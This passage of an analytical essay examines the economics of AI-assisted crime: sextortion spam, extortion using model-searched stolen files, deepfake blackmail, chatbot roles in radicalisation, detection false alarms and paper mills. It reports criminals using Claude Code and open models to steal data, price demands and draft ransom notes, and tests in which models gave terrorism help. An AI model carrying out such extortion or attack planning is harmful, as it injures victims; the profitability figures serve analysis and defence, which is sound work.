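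Di Girolamo argues that translation has widened the pool of workers as well as victims, since compounds can now recruit people whatever languages they speak. But the migration agency says the fake job advertisements still ask for strong English and a college education. Compounds may want such people for calls or difficult conversations, or recruiters may not have changed their advertisements yet.

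A better test would be the number of workers per victim, or per dollar stolen, but nobody has published reliable figures for either. Groups that no longer needed many workers would also be much harder to count, because they wouldn't need compounds. Interpol has seen more scam centres appear in the Americas, Africa and the Middle East, some of them run by local gangs. Growth in these regions is roughly what one would expect if models were helping groups without a large captive workforce, but criminals could also be copying the Southeast Asian business or moving to escape the police.

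## Extortion by bulk threats and by threats fitted to stolen data

An extortionist can demand money in the first message because the victim only has to be frightened, whereas a romance scammer spends weeks winning someone's trust before asking. People who believe the threat can pay without writing back, and the sender spends no more time on people who ignore it. The sender therefore has no reason to screen out sceptics, as Herley thought Nigerian scammers did, and can profit at success rates too low for a romance scammer to make money.

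OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. The group also used it to impersonate law enforcement, which usually means threatening people with arrest.

### Bulk emails about a recording that doesn't exist

In 2018, spammers began sending sextortion emails in very large numbers. The sender typically claims to have hacked the recipient's computer and recorded a compromising video. No such video exists, but the sender threatens to share it with the recipient's contacts unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin.

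Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, estimated what these emails earned. They started with 4,340,736 emails that a security company's spam filter had caught over about four months. The emails gave 12,533 Bitcoin addresses for payment. Bitcoin transactions are public, so the researchers could look up every address, and only 245 had ever received money. They added other addresses that the same people seemed to control, then removed payments that didn't fit the amounts demanded and transfers between the spammers. This left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth $1.30 to $1.35 million in total, or about $577 each.

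The filter had blocked all 4.3 million emails, so the payments came from people who received other copies. Dividing the payments by 4.3 million would therefore give a rate that is far too high, one payment per 1,900 emails. Nobody knows how many copies the spammers sent. To estimate the costs, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assumed that the spammers rented a botnet that sent 100 million emails a month for $10,000. At that rate, the spammers would have sent 1.1 billion emails in 11 months and received about two payments per million.

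| | Pharmacy spam, 2008 | Sextortion spam, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 350 million | 1.1 billion (assumed) |
| Payments | 28 (attempted) | About 2,300 |
| Success rate | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 480,000 |
| Average payment | Just under $100 | $577 |
| Takings per million emails | $8 | $1,200 |

At $100 per million emails, the spammers would break even with one payment per 5.8 million emails. If they sent 1.1 billion, the sextortion emails brought in about 12 times what they cost to send. The 1.1 billion is a guess, but the spammers would have had to send about 13 billion emails for the sending costs to equal their revenue. These figures leave out the cost of converting Bitcoin to ordinary money. The researchers consider the revenue a lower bound, although they couldn't rule out that some payments came from other scams using the same addresses.

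An extortionist who bluffs also avoids the bottleneck that Levchenko and colleagues found in pharmacy spam. They have no pills to ship and need no bank to accept card payments, and the victim can't reverse a Bitcoin transfer.

Language models can't make these emails much cheaper, because the spammers already had templates in about a dozen languages and varied the wording to get past filters. They asked for $745 on average in English and $249 in Spanish. Many emails quoted one of the recipient's passwords, and about half of the passwords the researchers checked appeared in old data breaches. The spammers didn't ask for more money when they had a password. They also reused the same Bitcoin addresses for different messages, so they couldn't easily tell which version worked best.

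A model could tailor each threat to facts about the recipient, but at three cents per email, each attempt would cost about 300 times as much. To break even, 1 in 19,000 personalised threats would have to succeed, about 25 times the success rate of the 2018 emails. In the Braunschweig phishing experiment, personalisation only about doubled the click rate.

### Searching stolen files for a secret

Models may be more useful to a criminal who has already broken into someone's computer. Such a criminal usually deploys ransomware next, but a victim with backups can refuse to pay. Carlini and colleagues argued that most people would pay more to protect some particular secret than to get their files back. Criminals rarely looked for such secrets because reading an ordinary person's files took too long.

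The researchers tested whether a model could do the reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each employee's emails and described the people that employee wrote to. It correctly inferred from clues scattered across many messages that one man was having an affair with a coworker.

Analysing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, and no cheaper model found the affair reliably. If the cost was $3,000, that is $20 per employee, and $3,000 for the one secret. The researchers' other searches show how much the cost of a secret can vary:

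- A model listened to 680 Enron phone calls and meetings for at most $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, or about $5 each.
- A model looked at a million random images from the web, at roughly a cent each, and found 12 with sensitive financial information, or more than $800 each.

Enron was committing fraud on a huge scale, so its phone calls probably contained far more incriminating material than most companies' calls would. Few people's files hold a secret worth thousands of dollars, and the attacker also has to pay to search the files that don't.

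Carlini and colleagues accepted that some of these attacks were too expensive in 2025 but expected prices to keep falling. They pointed to a small model that found passwords better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would cut the cost per employee from $20 to 20 cents. Models also work across languages. Conventional search software found more than 300 passwords in English text but only 21 in the same text translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the model's results hardly changed.

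*Ransomware 3.0* tested every stage of an attack except the break-in and the ransom negotiation. The researchers hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred ordinary ones on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Two freely downloadable models then ran the attack. They found 63% and 69% of the sensitive files on average and wrote a usable ransom note every time.

The larger model often refused to read what was in the files and succeeded in only 10–40% of runs, depending on the machine. The attack still continued, but with a less personal ransom note. The smaller model rarely refused, but it encrypted files correctly in only one of eight cases. Most of its mistakes were easy to correct for, but a few could have made the files unrecoverable even for a victim who paid, which would give other victims less reason to pay if they heard about it.

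### Whether small victims are worth extorting

*Ransomware 3.0* predicts that small victims will be worth extorting, because each run of the attack costs only about $0.70. The $577 average from the sextortion emails is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary person might pay. At that price, the attacker breaks even if about 1 victim in 820 pays, assuming that getting into the computer costs nothing.

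Breaking into a computer usually costs something. In the Braunschweig experiment, each click on an automated, personalised email cost about 40 cents. If one click in 50 gave the attacker control of a computer, each computer would cost $20. The table compares a model with a person who spends five hours reading the files at $20 an hour. The one-in-50 rate, the five hours and the $200 are invented.

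| Cost of getting in | Share that must pay if a person reads the files | Share that must pay if a model does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 6 | 1 in 820 |
| $20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 28 |
| $200 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |

The prediction about small victims is therefore most convincing for criminals who already control many computers, such as botnet owners. Extorting ordinary people is still unprofitable for anyone who has to spend $200 on each break-in.

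A small-time extortionist could instead spend the $20.70 on bluffs. At the 2018 prices and success rate, it would buy about 207,000 bulk emails and bring in about $250. To earn as much from stolen files, the extortionist would need 43% of victims to pay $577. Bulk emails may earn much less now, and the 2018 success rate was itself uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that tailored threats make more sense against small businesses and wealthy individuals, who could pay thousands, than against ordinary people.

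### Extortionists caught using models

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented case. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations within about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid, but didn't encrypt anything.

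Claude went through the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's finances and the regulations it might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say how many victims paid.

Carlini and colleagues had predicted something very close to this a few months earlier, except that these victims weren't small. If only one of the 17 organisations had paid the lowest demand, the criminal would still have made an average of about $4,400 per organisation, enough to pay someone $20 an hour for 220 hours of work on each. Attacks on organisations this size could therefore be profitable without a model, but Claude let one person do work that would otherwise have needed a team.

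Claude also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or extorting the individuals named in it. A charity's donors, for example, are the kind of small victims researchers were worried about. Anthropic didn't report that the criminal carried out this part of the plan. A victim has little reason to trust a promise to delete the data if the extortionist is considering selling it.

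Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases with large victims. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. Another criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from a company and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or by selling it. Some of these attackers also stole their victims' access keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks, so the victims paid for the models and the attackers did not pay even the $0.70.

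Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of what most criminals do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Most had used Claude to prepare attacks, mainly by writing malicious software. Only 2.8% of the recorded actions involved getting data out of a victim's network, and another 2.8% fell into the category that includes ransom attacks and sabotage. However, Anthropic's records would not include someone who downloads a model and uses it to search files on computers they already control.

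### Faked images and cloned voices

Before image generators, a blackmailer who wanted a real sexual image usually had to steal one or persuade the target to send it. Persuasion takes a conversation, as in a romance scam, and a fake image removes that step. If persuading an adult target took two hours at $20 an hour, the blackmailer would break even when 1 in 14 targets made the same $577 payment. Replacing the conversation with one of the $1 fakes that Hughes and colleagues found on sale would lower that rate to 1 in 577. A $1 fake still costs about 10,000 times as much as a bulk email whose sender claims to have a video.

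A cloned voice suits a different threat, in which a caller claims to be holding a relative hostage and plays what sounds like the relative pleading for help. The family can often expose the lie by phoning the relative, so the caller has to get the money within minutes. To do that, a person or software has to stay on the line with each family, and the cost of the call limits how many families a caller can try.

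### Reports of sextortion involving minors

Financial sextortion means threatening to share sexual images of someone unless they pay. Many of the victims are teenagers, and AP's *As teen sextortion surges* (2026) reports that some cases have ended in death.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation, received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). In Britain, under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. According to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, sextortion reports to the service in 2026 have already passed the total for 2025, and 95% involve boys. The FBI, which takes complaints from people of all ages, received more than 75,000 about sextortion in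 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026).

Reports can increase faster than the crime. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) notes that NCMEC attributed much of the rise in exploitation reports in early 2025 to a new American law that requires companies to report more. That law can't explain the rise in the British figures, which come from young people asking for help, but those figures may have risen because more teenagers had heard of the service.

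It's also hard to tell how much of this involves AI. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) that the blackmail of children had for years taken days or longer, and then became much faster in late 2023. Faked images could explain the change, but so could blackmailers getting better at obtaining real ones. NCMEC received more than 400,000 reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, up from 4,700 in 2023. These reports cover all kinds of child exploitation, and EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) warns that many don't establish what AI was used for.

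IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* provides more direct evidence. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said someone had faked or altered the images. This shows that fakes are reaching children, but not how many of the people responsible demanded money.

### Whether fake threats stop working once they are common

A bulk sextortion email works only on people who believe the video exists, and most would probably ignore it once they learned that millions of others got the same message. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues described the payments as almost steady from September 2018 to March 2019, but three months (October, November and January) brought in about 65% of the 11-month total. Payments may have dropped after January because people had recognised the scam or because the spammers sent fewer emails.

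Faked images are different because the victim already knows they are fake. The victim pays out of fear of what other people will think, so the threat weakens only when friends, family and classmates also expect fakes. A fake sexual image can still be humiliating when everyone knows it isn't real. Teenagers may have particular reason to fear that humiliation, so these threats could keep working on them long after adults have learned to dismiss them.

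If fakes become common enough, people could also dismiss real images as fake, which would make genuine blackmail material less valuable. Claiming that the material is fake is much less useful to a company whose stolen records include customers' names and card numbers, because the customers can check the details.

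## Radicalising a few people among many

A fraudster has to find enough victims to cover the cost of reaching them, but a violent movement can do terrible damage with one recruit. In 2019, one gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. If propaganda moves one reader in a million to commit such an attack, an audience of ten million would produce ten attackers, although most frauds would lose money at that success rate.

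Language models could make this worse by letting a movement write for very small groups. Hiring a writer for ten hours at $20 an hour costs $200, or 40 cents a person for a community of 500 with its own language and grievance. A model that produced the same text for ten cents would reduce that to 0.02 cents a person. Many propagandists are volunteers with limited time, and a model would save them hours rather than money.

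### How the worry developed

The claim that language models could help radicalise people is older than ChatGPT. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on extremist material. A year earlier, their research centre had got its predecessor, GPT-2, to write convincing manifestos, but only after 10 to 12 hours of training on real ones. A model trained on one ideology was also hard to switch to another. With only a few short examples, GPT-3 could imitate forum threads, answer questions as a committed conspiracy theorist would, and often write coherent Russian from English instructions.

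McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong but feared that an unregulated copy of GPT-3 could radicalise people on a large scale. Their experiments showed that GPT-3 could write text that would pass as genuine in an extremist forum. They didn't test the text on readers, so they were assuming that convincing text would create new extremists.

Later assessments paid more attention to automated conversation. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, suggested that extremists could recruit people by automating exchanges with them on social media. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, looked at the popularity of sex chatbots and warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", as GNET (2025) reports.

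Researchers still disagree about the size of the threat. A Middle East Media Research Institute report, described in Swindle's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), says that jihadists increasingly use AI models for propaganda, recruitment and operations. Subrahmanian, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), expects lower barriers to propaganda and recruitment but no overnight transformation. A UN report on terrorist propaganda in general, summarised in Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), warns that groups increasingly target children through games and online communities.

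### What chatbots did in known cases

In most known cases, people used a chatbot to plan an attack, and there is no sign that it gave them the idea. The best-known exception predates ChatGPT. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot "girlfriend". Police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Sarai seems to have been a companion for someone with a plan, and no movement had set it up to recruit people.

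More recent cases mostly involve research:

- The person behind the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.
- An al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025, as McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports.
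- The attacker in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 allegedly planned it with ChatGPT. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, add that attackers in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida may have used AI in the same way.
- Boko Haram militants told Cambridge researchers that they use chatbots "a lot" to improve their weapons and tactics, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026).

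The same ICCT article counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

These lists can't show that chatbots rarely radicalise anyone, because the people who compiled them were looking for planning. ICCT excluded propaganda, and the database behind an article in Small Wars Journal (2025) covers plots in which someone used AI for operational planning. Police are also more likely to recognise a question about explosives as evidence than months of sympathetic conversation.

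Planning and encouragement can overlap too. Terrorist groups used to rely on "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who used social media to encourage attackers abroad. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass says that lone attackers now get some of that support from chatbots, but doesn't claim that chatbots have replaced human planners.

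European totals show no surge in attacks. EU countries reported 45 attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, while arrests rose from 449 to 486, according to ASIS International. With numbers this small, a few extra attackers would be hard to spot.

The suspects seem to be getting younger. Euronews (2026) reports that minors and youths accounted for 42% of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, three times the 2021 level. The research it describes finds that radicalisation can now take weeks or days instead of months or years. It attributes this to short videos, recommendation algorithms and other factors, but not to chatbots. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the speed reliably, because researchers have to decide when a person's radicalisation started and finished.

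### Abundant propaganda and scarce attention

The main argument against worrying that low-yield attempts will radicalise a few people among many comes from *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), though the paper is about false news, not terrorism. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. In their view, making more would change little because there was already far more online than anyone read, it was free, and most people got their news from a few mainstream outlets. They also thought the cost of reaching people was a bigger constraint than the cost of writing.

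Suppose 10,000 people visit an extremist forum and each reads 20 posts a day. Together they read 200,000 posts, whether the forum has 1,000 new ones or 100,000. Adding thousands of generated posts can only matter if the posts people read are more persuasive than the old ones, or if the additional posts bring in new readers.

Experience since then has mostly supported the three researchers on elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

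Glazzard and colleagues apply similar reasoning to terrorism. In their view, people become terrorists through a messy process that depends heavily on other people, and nobody has shown how to automate it. They knew of no evidence that terrorists were using models to target susceptible individuals with propaganda. They also thought supporters might reject machine-made material as inauthentic, especially jihadists, who value religious authority. However, ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes younger supporters embracing AI-generated content.

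The demand argument is convincing for posts and videos aimed at the general public, but less reassuring about the few people who matter most here. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that a small, very active minority consumes most misinformation. That is reassuring about elections, but terrorist groups need to recruit only a few people. Extremist text is already abundant, but few people will talk to a lonely teenager at three in the morning, and a chatbot can do so at almost no cost. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative. It is less speculative now that Gressel and colleagues have had a program build trust with volunteers over a week of texting, though installing an app for a new friend is a far smaller step than joining a violent movement.

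### Why recruiters learn slowly

A scammer quickly finds out which message brought in money, but a propagandist usually doesn't find out who acted on a message, or whether anyone did. According to Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), people acting alone or in tiny groups were behind most of the EU's attacks and plots in 2025, and someone who reads propaganda and acts alone may never contact its author.

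Comparing messages is much harder when successes are rare. Suppose one message turns one reader in a million to violence and another turns two. A propagandist would have to show each message to about 23 million people, and hear about every success, to be fairly sure which works better. A scammer comparing messages that work once and twice in a thousand would need about 23,000 people for each.

Propagandists can count replies and shares instead, but those could predict violence as poorly as clicks predict theft. A movement that kept the messages with the most replies might only get better at attracting people who enjoy arguing online.

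### How far a conversation moves opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of human and AI persuaders. Nearly 7,000 people took part, most of them in conversations about British policy questions. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a non-political chat.

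| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans had good reason to try. The debaters, for instance, chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

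In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. So the models could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when acting cost people less than a pound.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A recruiter would therefore have to keep the conversation going, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider hard with people who aren't paid to take part.

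Models can also talk people out of extreme beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 responded to their reasons over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. This is encouraging because many researchers had thought facts couldn't change such people's minds. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

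It may be harder for a model to make someone's existing views more extreme than to weaken them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations designed to weaken people's confidence in their political views did so for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that conversations could strengthen that confidence. This is mildly reassuring, because a recruiter often has to strengthen a grievance that someone already has.

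Tailoring propaganda may also add little. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither customised messages nor conversation was much more persuasive than one generic message. If propaganda works the same way, being able to write for every tiny group matters less than it seems, except for reaching people who couldn't read the generic version.

### What average shifts leave out

All these experiments measure averages, and probably almost none of their participants were close to violence. If one person in a million would turn violent, a study of 7,000 people has less than a 1% chance of including such a person. A study would need about three million people to have a 95% chance.

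Nor can anyone work out the effect on that person from the average. Suppose willingness to commit violence follows a bell curve, and only one person in a million is willing enough to act. If propaganda pushed everybody a tenth of a standard deviation towards violence, which would count as a small effect in most surveys, the number willing enough to act would rise by about 60%. But the same average change could come entirely from moderate people becoming slightly less moderate, which would produce no new attackers. The average change could also be zero while a handful of isolated people changed completely.

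Switching sides on a policy question is also very different from deciding to kill someone. The experiments are good evidence that models argue well but weak evidence about terrorism, so neither the immediate shift of 12.9 points nor its decline to 1.9 points should much change how worried we are about terrorism.

### Ten thousand false alarms

The rarity of attackers is an even bigger problem for anyone trying to find them. Suppose a company or police force scans the messages of a million people, one of whom is planning an attack. If its software always catches the attacker and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

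If a share r of people are real cases, the software detects a share t of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, the chance that a flagged person is a real case is

r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

The table uses r = 1 in a million and t = 1.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged per million | Chance that a flagged person is a real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
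| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

One in a million is a reasonable estimate of the share of people planning terrorist violence. The 486 terrorism arrests in the EU in 2025 come to about one per million residents, although some of those people weren't planning violence and police surely missed others. Scanning all 450 million residents with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 4.5 million. If police spent ten hours on each flagged person, the checks would occupy about 55 officers for a full year per million residents.

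A second check removes fewer false alarms than its error rate suggests, because two programs reading the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. A novelist writing about a bomber could easily set off both. If the second check also had a 1% false-alarm rate and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100.

OpenAI had to make this kind of choice before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to ASIS International, it banned the attacker's account but decided that the messages did not show "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. Windeler and Rice say that the company's safety team had recommended contacting the police. The attacker opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. A lower threshold would have sent this case to the police, along with everyone else whose messages looked equally worrying. Outsiders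 can't judge whether that would have been worth it without knowing how many such people there were.

### Responses that don't depend on finding the attacker

A chatbot can respond carefully to everyone who brings it a violent grievance, by challenging their reasoning or suggesting they talk to somebody they trust, without anyone having to work out which of them is dangerous. Responding this way to 10,000 harmless people annoys them for a few minutes, which is far less harm than the police would do by wrongly suspecting them.

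Chatbots differ a lot in how they respond to users who are being radicalised. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested models at different stages of radicalisation and across several ideologies. According to *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, about 1 in 30 answers from mainstream models was in the higher-risk group, compared with 162 of 180 from a chatbot called Arya. The mainstream models' average risk score also rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over the course of a conversation. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations down. Companion chatbots were more likely to agree uncritically, which is worrying given the Chail case. The test measured what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show whether their answers would change a real person's mind.

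The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack, has tested 11 chatbots on similar conversations. Human judges decided whether each chatbot had made the user's ideology more extreme, and they often disagreed about where to draw the line. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation says in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that a majority of judges was therefore enough to fail a conversation. A mistake by the judges does little harm if it only makes a chatbot slightly too cautious.

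Refusing to help with weapons also works without identifying anyone, though it gets in the way of some students and journalists. Models could be much better at refusing. ICCT reports that Tech Against Terrorism tried terrorism-related requests on 27 models and got useful help from a third of them.

Police can also screen a group in which real cases are much more common. Suppose families, teachers and friends refer 10,000 people, and 1 in 100 of them is dangerous. A test with the same 1% false-alarm rate would then flag 99 innocent people along with the 100 dangerous ones, so about half the flags would be right. Referrals rely on somebody noticing, which is least likely for people who confide only in a chatbot.

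*Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) recommends that developers test models separately for different kinds of extremist, because jihadists, the far right, violent misogynists and people drawn to violence for its own sake use different language and symbols. They argue that much AI-generated extremist material gets past filters that look for slogans, weapons or open incitement. Simply widening those filters would catch more of it but also raise the false-alarm rate, so developers need to use knowledge of each group's language and symbols to make the filters more accurate as well as more sensitive.

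They also recommend that AI companies and social media platforms share warning signs. That could help them spot people who switch services or open new accounts after a ban, but it could also spread one company's false alarm about an innocent person to all the others.

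## Fraudulent research papers and other mass-produced publications

Journals have an easier detection problem than police looking for terrorists, because fake papers are far more common among submissions than terrorists are in the population. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) cite publishers who say that up to 1 in 7 of their submissions probably came from paper mills. At that rate, if a check caught every fake and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine papers, about 94% of the papers it flagged would be fake. But in *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024) give a range of 2% to 46% for manuscripts that journals received between 2019 and 2021.

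Catching a fake doesn't get rid of it, however, because the mill can try the next journal, usually for free.

### What it costs to get a fake paper published

More than 1,000 paper mills advertise openly on Google and Baidu, according to Sabel, Knaack and colleagues in *Fake publications in biomedical science*. They charge between $1,000 and $25,000, depending on the topic, the standing of the journal and whether the customer wants fake experiments. Mills also sell single places on a paper's author list. The first and last places cost the most, and prices rise once a journal has accepted the paper, as an editor-in-chief explains in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. Byrne and colleagues mention one mill whose 450 papers carried the names of more than 800 scholars from 300 universities.

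The break-even formula needs a small change here, because the mill writes the manuscript once, however many journals see it. If each submission costs s and a journal accepts it with probability q, the mill makes 1/q submissions on average. A published paper then costs

g + s/q

and at a fee of P the mill breaks even when q = s / (P − g).

Suppose a ghostwriter needs 40 hours at $20 an hour to write a manuscript that a model can produce for $5. Suppose also that each submission takes a clerk half an hour, which costs $10, and that one journal in ten accepts. All these numbers are invented except the fees.

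| | Written by a person | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $800 | $5 |
| Ten submissions | $100 | $100 |
| Profit at a $1,000 fee | $100 | $895 |
| Break-even acceptance rate at $1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Profit at a $5,000 fee | $4,100 | $4,895 |
| Break-even acceptance rate at $5,000 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 500 |

At $5,000 a paper, the mill was already so profitable that eliminating the cost of writing raises its profit by less than a fifth. The model makes a big difference only for cheap papers. It also helps people who would never have paid a mill but will spend an evening producing a paper themselves.

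Mill papers take up reviewers' time even when they are rejected. If half of the ten submissions go to two reviewers each, and each reviewer spends three hours, that is 30 hours of unpaid work, worth $600 at the same wage, compared with the $105 the mill spent. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, makes the general point that the cost of faking a paper is falling towards zero while peer review costs as much as ever. In practice, according to the *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors*, editors reject most mill papers without sending them out for review. This reduces the work for reviewers but not for editors.

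The example leaves out the time each submission takes. Journals generally forbid authors from submitting a paper to several of them at once, so ten attempts at six weeks each take more than a year. A customer who is up for promotion in the spring can't wait that long, so a mill that can guarantee acceptance is selling something much more valuable than a manuscript.

### Editors who let the papers in

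Some mills get that guarantee by bribing editors. Sabel and colleagues knew of at least 12 cases in which mills had offered editors cash for each paper or promised to cite their journals in other fakes. Mills also exploit journals that let authors suggest reviewers. The suggested expert may be someone at the mill using an invented email address, who sends the unsuspecting editor a glowing review.

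Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of such arrangements in PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. It had published 276,956 papers and retracted 702 of them. For each of its 18,329 editors, they tested whether the editor had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or criticised on the review site PubPeer, than chance would explain. They flagged 45 editors (0.25%), who had handled 1.3% of all the papers and 30.2% of the retracted ones. About 1 in 17 of the papers these editors accepted was retracted, compared with 1 in 560 for the other editors.

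Some of this gap exists because the researchers chose editors partly for having many retractions. A journal that distrusts an editor will probably also recheck that editor's other papers. These effects less easily explain the links between the editors. One group, from institutions in four countries, sent most of their own papers to each other between 2020 and 2023, and PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of what the group accepted. But Richardson and colleagues can't tell whether a commercial paper mill organised this or the editors were just doing each other favours.

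The researchers also followed a business called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Universities often give credit only for papers in journals that a major index such as Scopus covers, so a journal removed from the index is useless to ARDA's customers. Scopus later removed 13 of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's 2020 list. ARDA dropped a group of these in May 2021 and replaced them with others, a practice the researchers call journal hopping.

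Seventeen of the 188 journals that ARDA has listed over the years appear to have been hijacked, meaning that a mill has taken complete control of a once-legitimate journal and no longer has to get papers past an editor. Some of the papers in ARDA's journals are unrelated to the journal's subject. For example, the researchers found an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

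The number of papers suspected of coming from paper mills has been doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles every 15 years. Better detection could explain part of that growth, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. Language models can't explain much of it, because the researchers projected their trends forward from 2020, when paper mills were already growing and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

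Retraction does little to slow paper mills. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that researchers could look up, and a mill that has already collected its fee loses nothing when a journal retracts the paper years later.

### A flood of papers from public health data

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that publishing changed after ChatGPT. The researchers counted papers whose title or abstract named any of 36 health datasets, such as NHANES (a long-running survey of Americans' health) or FAERS (the US regulator's file of reported drug side effects). For each dataset, they fitted a statistical forecast to the 2014–2022 counts and compared it with the number of papers published in 2023–2025.

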